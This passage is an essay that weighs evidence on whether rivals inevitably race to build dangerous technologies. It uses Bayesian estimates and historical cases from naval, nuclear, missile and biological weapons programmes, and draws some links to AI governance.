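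If both sides prefer mutual restraint, an offer to stop is worth taking seriously as a way to coordinate. But it is evidence that people's dispositions have changed only if someone gives something up to act on it.

### How far one case should move an opinion

Bayes' rule can measure how much stronger the evidence from a hard case is than the evidence from an easy one. It multiplies the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

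In an example with made-up numbers, someone puts the probability that dispositions have changed, whether inherited or learned, at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. A government then passes up a weapon of doubtful value, which has a probability of 0.8 if dispositions have changed and 0.5 if they have not. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so the odds become 1.6 to 9, or a probability of about 15 per cent.

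Now suppose the restraint required a sacrifice and no rival could verify it. People whose dispositions had changed might show such restraint 40 per cent of the time, and those whose dispositions had not changed perhaps 2 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds that dispositions have changed become 20 to 9, a probability of about 69 per cent.

| What happens | Probability if dispositions changed | Probability if they did not | Estimate of change, from 10% |
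|---|---|---|---|
| Easy restraint | 0.8 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Costly, unverified restraint | 0.4 | 0.02 | 69% |
| A race instead of that costly restraint | 0.6 | 0.98 | 6% |

Restraint that requires a sacrifice would be strong evidence that people have changed, because it is much less likely if they haven't. But such restraint is less likely than not even if people have changed, so a race in the same situation is only mild evidence against change. It lowers the estimated probability that people have changed from 10 to about 6 per cent.

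The costly case depends almost entirely on the 0.02, which nobody can measure. If leaders sometimes hold back because they believe a race would destroy them too, the figure might be 0.1, and the estimate would then rise only to 31 per cent. Laboratory results also give some reason for caution. If about half of Yoder and Haynes's players were benign, cooperation at the highest stakes had a likelihood ratio of just under 6, which would raise the estimate from 10 to about 39 per cent, although telling benign players from hostile ones is not quite the same as detecting a change over time. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, concede that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously, but they think the exercise still helps to locate disagreements. Two historians who argue about human nature may find that they differ only over how often frightened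 leaders hold back out of prudence, which they can check against the historical record.

Seven independent easy cases would in principle move the estimate further than one hard case, since 1.6 to the seventh power is about 27. But seven governments that gave up a weapon because they had all signed the same treaty are closer to one observation.

People who start from different estimates should at least revise them in the same direction. Someone who began at 1 per cent would reach about 17 per cent after the costly case. But *The Price of Peace* (2020), a study of how people react to costly signals, found that those who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their minds, so the signals widened disagreement. A hawk who remains unconvinced by a rival's restraint may be reacting more to his own suspicions than to the evidence.

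### Why an average shift may not be enough

Even if the evidence showed that people had become more willing to hold back, a race could still start, because one actor may be enough to start it. If five actors can build a technology and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is about 59 per cent (0.9^5). For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each actor would need about a 98 per cent chance of holding back.

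If the five actors decide independently and their average probability of holding back is 0.9, the chance that all of them hold back is at most 59 per cent. It falls to 50 per cent if four are certain to hold back and the last is as likely as not to race. As in Baliga and Sjöström's model, the outcome depends on how willingness to race is distributed, and a few eager actors can cancel out a large improvement in everyone else.

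The most eager actor need not be malicious either. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a case in which several people can each take a step that affects everyone. All want the common good, but each makes random errors in judging whether the step is worthwhile. The step goes ahead if the most optimistic person favours it, even if the group's average judgement is excellent. If the step's net harm equals the typical error, one person alone would take it about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one takes it is about half.

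*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Participants shared a goal but had different information, and they generally acted alone too often. When only a few could act and they knew the stakes were high, reluctance to bear sole responsibility for a bad outcome made them more careful. That is somewhat encouraging for a technology that only five actors can build, but unlike the participants, rivals usually don't share a goal.

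When actors watch each other, their choices are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance that all of them hold back. If four of the five copy the first, that chance is 90 per cent. If instead each is tempted to race because the others are holding back, it can fall as low as 50 per cent, even though each still holds back 90 per cent of the time. An agreement can move the chance toward 90 per cent, especially if it lets the actors check on each other. Sharing information also helps where they disagree about the danger. But if every party makes its restraint conditional on everyone else's, the most reluctant party can wreck the agreement for all. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, because one actor can block something instead of starting it.

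This also means that a race does not prove that nobody has changed. Even if four of five governments had changed profoundly, a historian who saw only the resulting race would conclude that none had.

### The burden of proof

It is reasonable to predict a race because rivals have usually raced, provided that the new case resembles the old ones in the ways that mattered and that rivals really have usually raced. The second condition is hard to check because rivalries that never became races may go unrecorded. Suppose a historian knows of ten rivalries, eight of which became races, a rate of 80 per cent. If ten more rivalries ended with plans that were never carried out, and nobody wrote about them, the real rate is 40 per cent.

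In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people remember new weapons and failed arms control but mostly forget the weapons that nobody built. Even when people recall such a weapon, they may decide that it could never have worked and that rivals would have raced to build it if they had seen a chance. That reasoning makes the claim that rivals always race impossible to refute, because every counterexample is dismissed as a case where restraint was easy.

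Not every abandoned project is evidence of restraint. Maas grants that some actors stopped because the technology looked unworkable or too expensive, and others because of infighting or political instability. He finds only a few cases that seem to reflect real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

Evidence that people have changed would be that they now turn down equally tempting technologies more often than they used to. A project that died of bureaucratic infighting is almost worthless as evidence of this, though it is relevant to predicting whether a race will happen, since infighting may kill the next project too. If people gave up tempting weapons centuries ago, their restraint is evidence against the idea that human nature makes racing inevitable, but also against the idea that restraint is new.

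Anyone who claims that human dispositions have changed has to show it, because simpler explanations are nearly always available. Those who call a race inevitable also have to show that the cases they cite are fair comparisons and that the conditions behind those cases still hold. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2025), an ethicist's essay in Discover Magazine, says it is misleading to claim that nobody can stop AI, and describes that claim as the latest version of an old belief that technology follows a fixed course.

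The default has practical consequences for a government. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point out that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has real effects even if it is false. A government that demands proof that human nature has changed before it will hold back is asking for more than its trust threshold requires.

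## Races of the twentieth century and the fears behind them

A government that starts a race may be wrong about its rival. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that American experts have twice sprinted to build a new weapon because they wrongly believed an enemy was a serious competitor, first with the atomic bomb and then during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. They want governments to examine the evidence carefully before starting a sprint, though they don't think every such fear is mistaken or that every mistaken sprint does harm.

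If some races began because governments misjudged their rivals' progress, better information could have prevented them, whatever human nature is like. But a government can be wrong about a rival's progress and still right that the rival wants the weapon. It can also keep building after learning the truth, in which case fear was probably never its only reason.

### Battleships before 1914

Germany began to build a large battle fleet under laws its parliament passed in 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, wanted a fleet so large that the Royal Navy could beat it only by losing too many ships to face France or Russia afterwards, though he didn't expect to outbuild Britain. He thought Britain would then avoid a fight and make concessions elsewhere. In a memorandum of 1897 he had called Britain Germany's most dangerous naval enemy, so British officials who suspected he was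 building against them were right.

German officers were also afraid. They thought the Royal Navy might attack before they were strong enough to resist, as it had in 1807, when it bombarded Copenhagen and took the fleet of neutral Denmark. Admiral John Fisher, who ran the Royal Navy from 1904, did suggest such an attack to King Edward VII, who told him he must be mad. No British government took up the idea.

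Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, with ten heavy guns where earlier battleships usually had four. All older battleships now looked obsolete, and since Britain owned more of them than anyone else, Germany suddenly had less ground to make up. (Fisher's defenders reply that the Americans and Japanese were already planning similar ships.)

The great alarm came in the winter of 1908–09, when the Admiralty heard that German yards were gathering materials for ships the German parliament had not yet funded, and that the arms maker Krupp had expanded its works. In March 1909 ministers told the House of Commons that Germany might have seventeen dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The cabinet had been arguing over whether to order four or six that year, but after a public campaign for eight, it ordered eight. In the spring of 1912 Germany had nine. Tirpitz had placed two contracts early, apparently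 to stop shipbuilders from fixing prices, but he had no secret programme.

Fear doesn't explain all of this. Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted a navy to match Germany's standing in the world, and Tirpitz's office grew in importance with every new law. In Britain, H. H. Mulliner, one of the people who had warned the Admiralty about Krupp, was the managing director of an arms firm that wanted naval orders.

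By August 1914 Britain had about 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers, and Germany about 17. The race had already slackened, though German leaders were as fearful as before. From around 1912 they put more of their money into the army, because they had come to worry more about Russia and France than about Britain.

### The atomic bomb and the man who left

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Leo Szilard, a refugee physicist from Hungary, had largely drafted. It warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, had similar fears. Miller (2005), in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, quotes an article in which Rotblat recalled convincing himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using such a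 bomb. He never imagined that the Allies would use theirs, even against the Germans.

Belfield and Ruhl recount that Hitler decided in June 1942 against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the raw materials and labour were needed elsewhere. The United States Army set up the Manhattan Project that summer. In 1944 the project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP.

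Belfield and Ruhl still think the scientists were right to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. This seems fair. A mistake could have given the Nazis a monopoly on the bomb, so the scientists would have needed to be almost certain that Germany would not build one before holding back. Their fear was mistaken, but a calm and well-meaning person could have shared it.

What happened when the fear went away is harder to explain. In November 1944 Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the armies into Europe, found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists had made little progress toward a bomb. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later recalled telling an army officer it was good that the Americans wouldn't have to use their own bomb. The officer answered that they would use such a weapon if they had it.

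By then the project had several other reasons to continue. Japan was still fighting. James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that the cost was nearing two billion dollars and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. Some of its leaders also already had another rival in mind. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat doesn't vouch for the exact words, but he was sure of the meaning, and it shocked him because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany.

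In late 1944, when it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily showed that its details were false, but he still had to promise not to discuss his reasons with anyone. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once the German danger had passed.

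Rotblat wondered why others for whom Germany had been the main motive did not leave too. From conversations before he left and long afterwards, he concluded that the most common reason was scientific curiosity. People wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought all these people were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

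This is one man's explanation, four decades later, of a choice he had rejected. Because he kept silent at the time, colleagues who shared his doubts could not learn that he had acted on them, so the fact that nobody followed him is weaker evidence about their characters than it seems. Still, hardly any of the reasons he lists involve fear of a rival bomb. Rotblat also did not claim to be a different kind of person. He wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose, because moral ideas "seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts".

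### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and American officials began to argue about whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, and might release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met at the end of October. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the promise to depend on the Soviet response. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, argued for building the bomb in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) also wanted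 to go ahead.

| Point at issue | The committee | Strauss and the Joint Chiefs |
|---|---|---|
| Would it work? | Better than even chance within five years | Better than even chance, perhaps in two years |
| Would the Soviet Union build one? | Perhaps not within ten years, and an American effort would not deter it | It had the ability and might be well along |
| What if only the Soviet Union had one? | American atomic bombs could retaliate just as effectively | "Intolerable" |
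| What would renouncing it achieve? | An example that might set limits to war | Disbelief in Moscow and perhaps a Soviet monopoly |
| Was it immoral? | It might become "a weapon of genocide" | All war is horrible, and the atomic bomb had looked just as bad at first |

Both sides thought the hydrogen bomb would probably work, and the committee trusted the Soviet leaders no more than Strauss did. The two sides disagreed mainly about how bad it would be to come second. In the same report, the committee asked for more nuclear material and for atomic weapons suited to the battlefield. Its members could recommend restraint partly because they thought that, with a large atomic stockpile, the country would lose little by it.

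Fermi and Rabi answered the worry about cheating by pointing out that a working bomb would need tests, which they thought the United States could probably detect even without inspectors. Lilienthal (1949) reported to Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* that the commission itself had split three to two against the weapon. Even the two in favour, Strauss and Gordon Dean, at first recommended secret talks with Moscow before going ahead, though Strauss omitted that step from his letter two weeks later.

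Strauss wrote that the danger of the weapon "does not reside in its physical nature but in human behavior". He meant this as an argument for building it, although the same point could have supported restraint. His case depended heavily on his view of the rival's character, since he thought "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon for moral reasons.

Truman asked the secretaries of state and defense and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who assisted them, says in Johnson's *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (1990) that nobody in the department's group needed persuading, because they all felt there was no real choice. Secretary of State Dean Acheson talked at length with opponents of the hydrogen bomb but wasn't convinced. Arneson says that if the United States had held back, the Russians would certainly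 have built it, and so would the British, the French and "maybe even Pakistan". Nobody was worried about a Pakistani hydrogen bomb in 1950, so he was probably mixing some later reasons into his memory of the decision.

Members of Congress's atomic energy committee also pushed for an immediate programme after visiting the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos, and the commissioners described several scientists as "missionaries for the project". The Joint Chiefs wanted the weapon for attack as well as deterrence. But the Soviet threat seems to have been decisive. At the final meeting, which reportedly lasted seven minutes, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, and his advisers said they could. His *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (31 January 1950) announced only that work on all atomic weapons would "continue". According to the New York Review of Books, he secretly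 ordered an all-out effort in March.

The United States set off a full hydrogen explosion in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller device that used some of the same reactions in August 1953, and in November 1955 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (1955) told the president about a Soviet test of one to five megatons. Both countries had studied the idea for years and started high-priority programmes at about the same time. The advocates were right that the Soviet Union would build the bomb, and the committee was too hopeful in suggesting that it might take more than a decade. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from building it, and that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

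Truman did not necessarily have to hurry. The Soviet programme was not ahead, and the United States could have relied on its atomic bombs while it waited for a Soviet test. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York judged in hindsight that the committee had been basically correct. An American example of restraint would probably not have changed Stalin's mind, but setting one might have done the United States little harm.

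### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. That December American intelligence reported that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might even be a crash effort. Analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough intercontinental missiles to blackmail the United States or destroy its bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

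In an internal history, the CIA (1975) attributed the dispute mainly to a major gap in information, which spies, intercepted signals and satellite photographs closed only in late 1961. That summer, estimates of the number of Soviet launchers still ranged from a few to 125. In September, the intelligence agencies cut the figure to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force, which would operate most of America's own long-range missiles, dissented and estimated about 50. One would expect this error from an organisation with something to gain, though it doesn't prove bad faith.

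Belfield and Ruhl repeat a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear analyst, that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four missiles, against about forty American ones. Four may be close to the true number, but the September estimate was higher and much less certain. The agencies also counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, so people in Hamburg had reason to fear Soviet missiles.

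Domestic politics also sustained the belief in a missile gap. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, although the CIA director had briefed him on the conflicting estimates that July. In February 1961 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House played down the remark. The administration still expanded the missile force. McNamara reportedly told White House aides that Congress would murder him if he asked for fewer Minuteman missiles. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines.

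Belfield and Ruhl think better intelligence could have delayed these weapons. Perhaps it could have in 1957, before the programmes expanded, but accurate intelligence arrived in 1961 and did little to stop them. The agencies dispelled fears of a missile gap in an estimate that also forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, so anyone who wanted a reason to keep building still had one.

The truth also frightened the Soviets. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far ahead. Soviet leaders already knew this, but now they learned the Americans knew it too. The next year Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, and most historians think he did so partly to offset the American lead.

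### Soviet germ weapons

At the end of 1971, just before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes 40 to 50 facilities that carried on the work for two decades in breach of the treaty. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told Congress that over 60,000 people took part, stockpiling hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Alibek was deputy head of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that ran more than half of the programme, until he defected in 1992.

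President Nixon ended America's own programme in 1969, but the Soviets assumed it had secretly continued, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). Alibek has said he believed this himself until he toured American laboratories in December 1991.

American agencies had helped plant the idea. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they had a double agent claim that the work was continuing in secret. Leitenberg says the National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and that the operation ended by the middle of that year. The Soviet expansion came a few months later.

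Leitenberg's judgement of whether the deception influenced the Soviet programme seems to have shifted. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises his 2012 book with Raymond Zilinskas, which held that the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating, and that this belief gave the programme some impetus. Two years later he concluded, from interviews with former officials and senior scientists, that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception.

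Those papers begin some fifteen years after the decision, so the lack of evidence in them proves little about 1971. At Biopreparat, even managers lacked the clearance to know why the leadership had decided as it did, so Alibek's testimony is good evidence of what people there believed about America but poor evidence of the Central Committee's motives. Leitenberg's conclusion is only about the deception, and Soviet leaders might have expected the Americans to cheat even if no double agent had misled them.

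Other facts suggest that fear of an American germ programme was not the main cause. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American sites. The delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. The programme was also secret, so it could not deter anyone. The Soviet military kept factories ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if a major war seemed close, which fits a general fear of war better than a race in biology.

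Leitenberg assigns much of the responsibility to a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff, and officials who oversaw the arms industry. Military money also gave the scientists a way to catch up in genetics, which Stalin's favourite agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, had wrecked in the Soviet Union. These interests outlasted the rivalry. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about it and denied it. In documents that the National Security Archive posted with *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), his colleagues debate how to keep up the deception. His generals also habitually lied to him, and he was losing control of the country.

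### How often the fear was mistaken

Belfield and Ruhl's argument holds up well on one point. None of the governments that took fright was actually behind.

| Who was afraid | Did the rival want the weapon? | Was the rival ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, of German dreadnoughts in 1909 | Yes | No |
| United States, of a German atomic bomb | Not as a crash programme after 1942 | No |
| United States, of a Soviet hydrogen bomb | Yes | No |
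| United States, of Soviet missiles | Yes | No |
| Soviet Union, of American germ weapons | No, after 1969 | No |

But in three of the five cases, the rival did want the weapon and was working on it. With better intelligence, those governments would have known that they had more time, and they might have used it to negotiate or to build less, but they would still have had a rival. Belfield and Ruhl chose the two cases that best support their argument, and even in the missile gap the mistake was about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have and when.

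The table also leaves out the fears that were correct. German admirals knew that the British fleet was larger. Soviet leaders in 1945 and 1961 knew that the United States was ahead, and they had good reason to hurry. When the stronger side speeds up because of a false alarm, the weaker side has good reason to be afraid. The Manhattan Project began as a race with no serious rival, but it led to one with the Soviet Union, whose spies had stolen many of the project's secrets.

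Governments can't always count on a rival to correct their mistakes, because the rival may want them to be wrong. Khrushchev wanted Americans to overestimate his missiles, and the FBI wanted Soviet officials to be wrong about American germ research. Belfield and Ruhl expect this problem to be worse with software, which is harder to verify than most weapons. They cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could fairly easily fake advances in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying them.

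Governments have also underestimated their rivals. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American intelligence on Soviet germ weapons was thin and often dubious throughout the 1970s. The United States suspected some cheating but had little idea of its scale, and did not restart its own germ weapons programme. This was less dangerous than one might expect, probably because the United States could have answered a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer's committee had reasoned the same way about the hydrogen bomb.

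Fear explains the start of most of these programmes better than their continuation. If fear alone had driven them, the Manhattan Project should have wound down in late 1944 and the American missile programme in late 1961. Instead, one physicist left the Manhattan Project, and the missile force kept growing. Fear may simply have shifted to a new object, as Groves's remark suggests, but the physicists' curiosity, the Air Force's budget and McNamara's worries about Congress would have been there anyway.

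### What five chosen races can show

These races happened under a German emperor, elected governments in Britain and the United States, and a communist dictatorship, so no single political system can be responsible for all of them. But the people involved did not all respond alike. Every member of Oppenheimer's committee who attended the meeting opposed the hydrogen bomb, and so did three of the five commissioners, though they knew about the Soviet test and had much the same technical advice as Strauss. Whatever dispositions they shared with him were not enough to make them want to race.

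The five cases can't show how often rivals race, because all five were races. They are also not independent of one another. The Soviet atomic bomb drew a good deal on the Manhattan Project, the hydrogen bomb debate began with the Soviet test, and the missiles of the 1950s were built to carry the resulting warheads. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and the Soviet Union, and another pair of rivals might have behaved differently.

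These cases cannot show whether people have become more or less inclined to race, because the dangers differed too much. British ministers in 1909 feared losing control of the sea, while Truman's advisers feared the destruction of their cities.

Whether a rivalry counts as a race depends on which side one looks at. After 1969, the Soviet government expanded its germ weapons programme while suspecting the United States of doing the same. The United States had the same technology but kept its own programme closed during those years.

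## Dangerous technologies that states and scientists gave up

The United States closed its germ weapons programme while a hostile and secretive rival was free to keep one. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that such choices are common and that the world "barely pursues any technologies". If so, the races for battleships and bombs are a few memorable cases among many in which people held back, and those who think races are inevitable can't treat the American decision as a rare exception.

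### How common restraint is

According to Grace, worries about safety or ethics have slowed valuable technologies, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and much of medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but adds that these may not be useful.

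She thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose, even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. The delay is a good reason to doubt that every valuable technology gets built promptly, but it isn't an example of restraint.

AI Impacts, which Grace co-founded, is stricter. It counts only cases where an actor gave up a large gain on ethical grounds, for other people's safety, or over risks that the actor doesn't personally believe in. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, separates these from cases where people merely failed to pursue their own interests, such as the delay in nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War.

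Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases for the project. The first was geoengineering, which could reduce global warming and would cost a small fraction of the damage it prevented. Climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. The second was nuclear power, where regulation and public opposition reduced construction from about 1970. Builders then had fewer chances to learn how to make plants cheaper, so plants stayed expensive and were easier to reject. The third was the deliberate infection of volunteers to test vaccines, which might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier. People blame ethics boards for approving a trial that goes badly, but rarely for blocking one that would have gone well.

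AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back a very valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them, and that scientists have unusual influence early on. Scientists can also use that influence to weaken a norm. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Norms also vary between countries. Italy banned nuclear power while France embraced it, which suggests that the restraint came from politics and learned attitudes rather than anything inherited.

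None of the three cases involved much fear of a rival. Italy could give up nuclear power without worrying about what France might do with its reactors. Drug companies did compete to produce a covid vaccine, but similar ethical rules bound the leading Western firms, so none of them fell behind the others by obeying. These cases are evidence that people can resist profit, but they reveal little about whether people can resist fear. The group lists weapons only as plausible cases that it hasn't investigated.

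Matthijs Maas's broader survey covers delay, restraint and the abandonment of finished technologies. He says it contains about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis. His Verfassungsblog essay mentions radiological "death dust", weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It also mentions early electric cars, which he says lost out because petrol cars seemed more masculine. Electric cars also had a short range, so the 160 cases shouldn't all be taken as examples of people resisting a technology that tempted them.

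His most useful figure for judging races is that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Ten countries are generally thought to have built the bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. If each programme belonged to a different country, between two thirds and three quarters of the programmes never produced a weapon. Some of these countries never seriously pursued a bomb, and many had a nuclear-armed ally. Even so, a forecast that every state able to start a programme would finish it would have been wrong most of the time.

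Maas thinks the record of restraint is better than rational self-interest would predict, but he doesn't expect it to carry over easily to AI. Past restraint often involved technologies that took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, or technologies that a single institution controlled.

### Battleships after 1921

The race before 1914 was about battleships, and another began within a few years of the armistice. The United States and Japan continued the building programmes they had started during the war, and Britain felt forced to match them. The American and Japanese navies each saw the other as its most likely enemy, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021).

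In November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 large warships, half of them still under construction, if Britain would scrap 23 and Japan 25. In the final agreement, America gave up 771,000 tons of ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) limited America and Britain to 525,000 tons each in the long term, and Japan to 315,000. Each country had six months to make its surplus ships unfit for war, and had to sink them, break them up or convert them to targets. With a few exceptions, no country could build new battleships for ten years.

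Japan's navy thought it was giving up the ability to win a war in the western Pacific, which it had calculated would take at least 70 per cent of American strength. The US Navy had reached much the same figure, which is why the Americans insisted on 60. Kato Tomosaburo, an admiral and Japan's navy minister, overruled his protesting officers and accepted the limit to protect the country's finances and its relations with the United States. In return he got a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, which made it much harder for the American fleet to operate near Japan. Britain gave up its lead at sea, but it feared coming third if the race continued.

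So all three governments would rather halt together than race. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of agreements between the world wars, judges that saving money mattered at least as much as the desire for peace. A government that cheated would also have gained little at first, because battleships took years to build and the others could start their own once they noticed. The governments therefore needed fairly little trust in one another to agree to a halt.

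The negotiators created no inspectorate and apparently never considered one. They relied on good faith and on naval attachés, the officers each country posted to its embassies. The 1968 study found that countries mostly kept the naval agreements they had negotiated, while Germany repeatedly broke, despite inspections, the disarmament terms that the victors had imposed at Versailles. The study overstated some signatories' compliance. It reported that Germany honoured a later naval pact with Britain, but the battleship *Bismarck* displaced over 41,000 tons, and Germany had declared 35,000. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers were also overweight. These were much smaller breaches than building a secret fleet, which would have been very hard to hide.

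Promises that nobody could check did less good. American officers suspected that Japan was fortifying Pacific islands it had closed to foreign observers. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's researchers found nothing in Japanese records to support this, and Japan seems to have kept its word. But the suspicion helped convince American officials that Japan was unlikely to honour any treaty.

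Some of the competition moved to smaller warships and aircraft carriers. Britain said it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the others wanted, and according to Naval Gazing (2018), the dispute led the conference to leave the number of smaller warships unlimited. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, explain that the battleship quotas were nearly full and the carrier quotas nearly empty, so navies turned unfinished hulls into carriers. The treaty thereby hastened the development of the weapon that would replace the battleship. Still, battleship construction did almost stop, so Arms Control Wonk goes too far in calling the ten-year halt a "fiction" for such reasons.

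In 1930 the powers limited most other warships too. Under the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps), they also agreed not to start replacement battleships through 1936. But Japan had begun to want an empire more than savings, and its public had come to see the 60 per cent ratio as a sign that the West considered itself racially superior. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave. The remaining limits collapsed in 1938, when Japan refused to say whether its new battleships complied with them, according to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty*. Restraint had lasted almost fifteen years, and Japan's ambition and wounded pride did more to end it than any discovery that a rival had cheated.

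The United States kept its fleet below the treaty's limits, and in 1936 it did not plan to reach them until 1942. This restraint looks more like a learned dislike of armaments than the treaty does, because no agreement required it and Japan was still building ships. But Americans also wanted to save money and had an ocean between themselves and Japan, and they began to rearm heavily once war looked likely. Some historians think the earlier restraint encouraged Japanese expansion.

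### Nixon and germ weapons

President Nixon made a promise that was much harder to check. On 25 November 1969 he renounced deadly biological weapons, without a treaty, inspectors or any Soviet concession. He added toxins three months later. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stockpile and kept only defensive research. When Nixon renounced the weapons, the programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

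Germ weapons were nevertheless easy for the United States to give up. Germs act slowly and unpredictably. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled the president saying he would answer a germ attack with nuclear bombs. Officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. Because the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads, it had good reason to want everyone to regard germ weapons as illegitimate.

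Nixon's other decisions also suggest that he did not give up biological weapons out of a new aversion to dangerous weapons. His administration kept its chemical weapons and continued to use herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. In 1970 it began to deploy missiles that each carried several nuclear warheads, partly because it feared Soviet missile defences.

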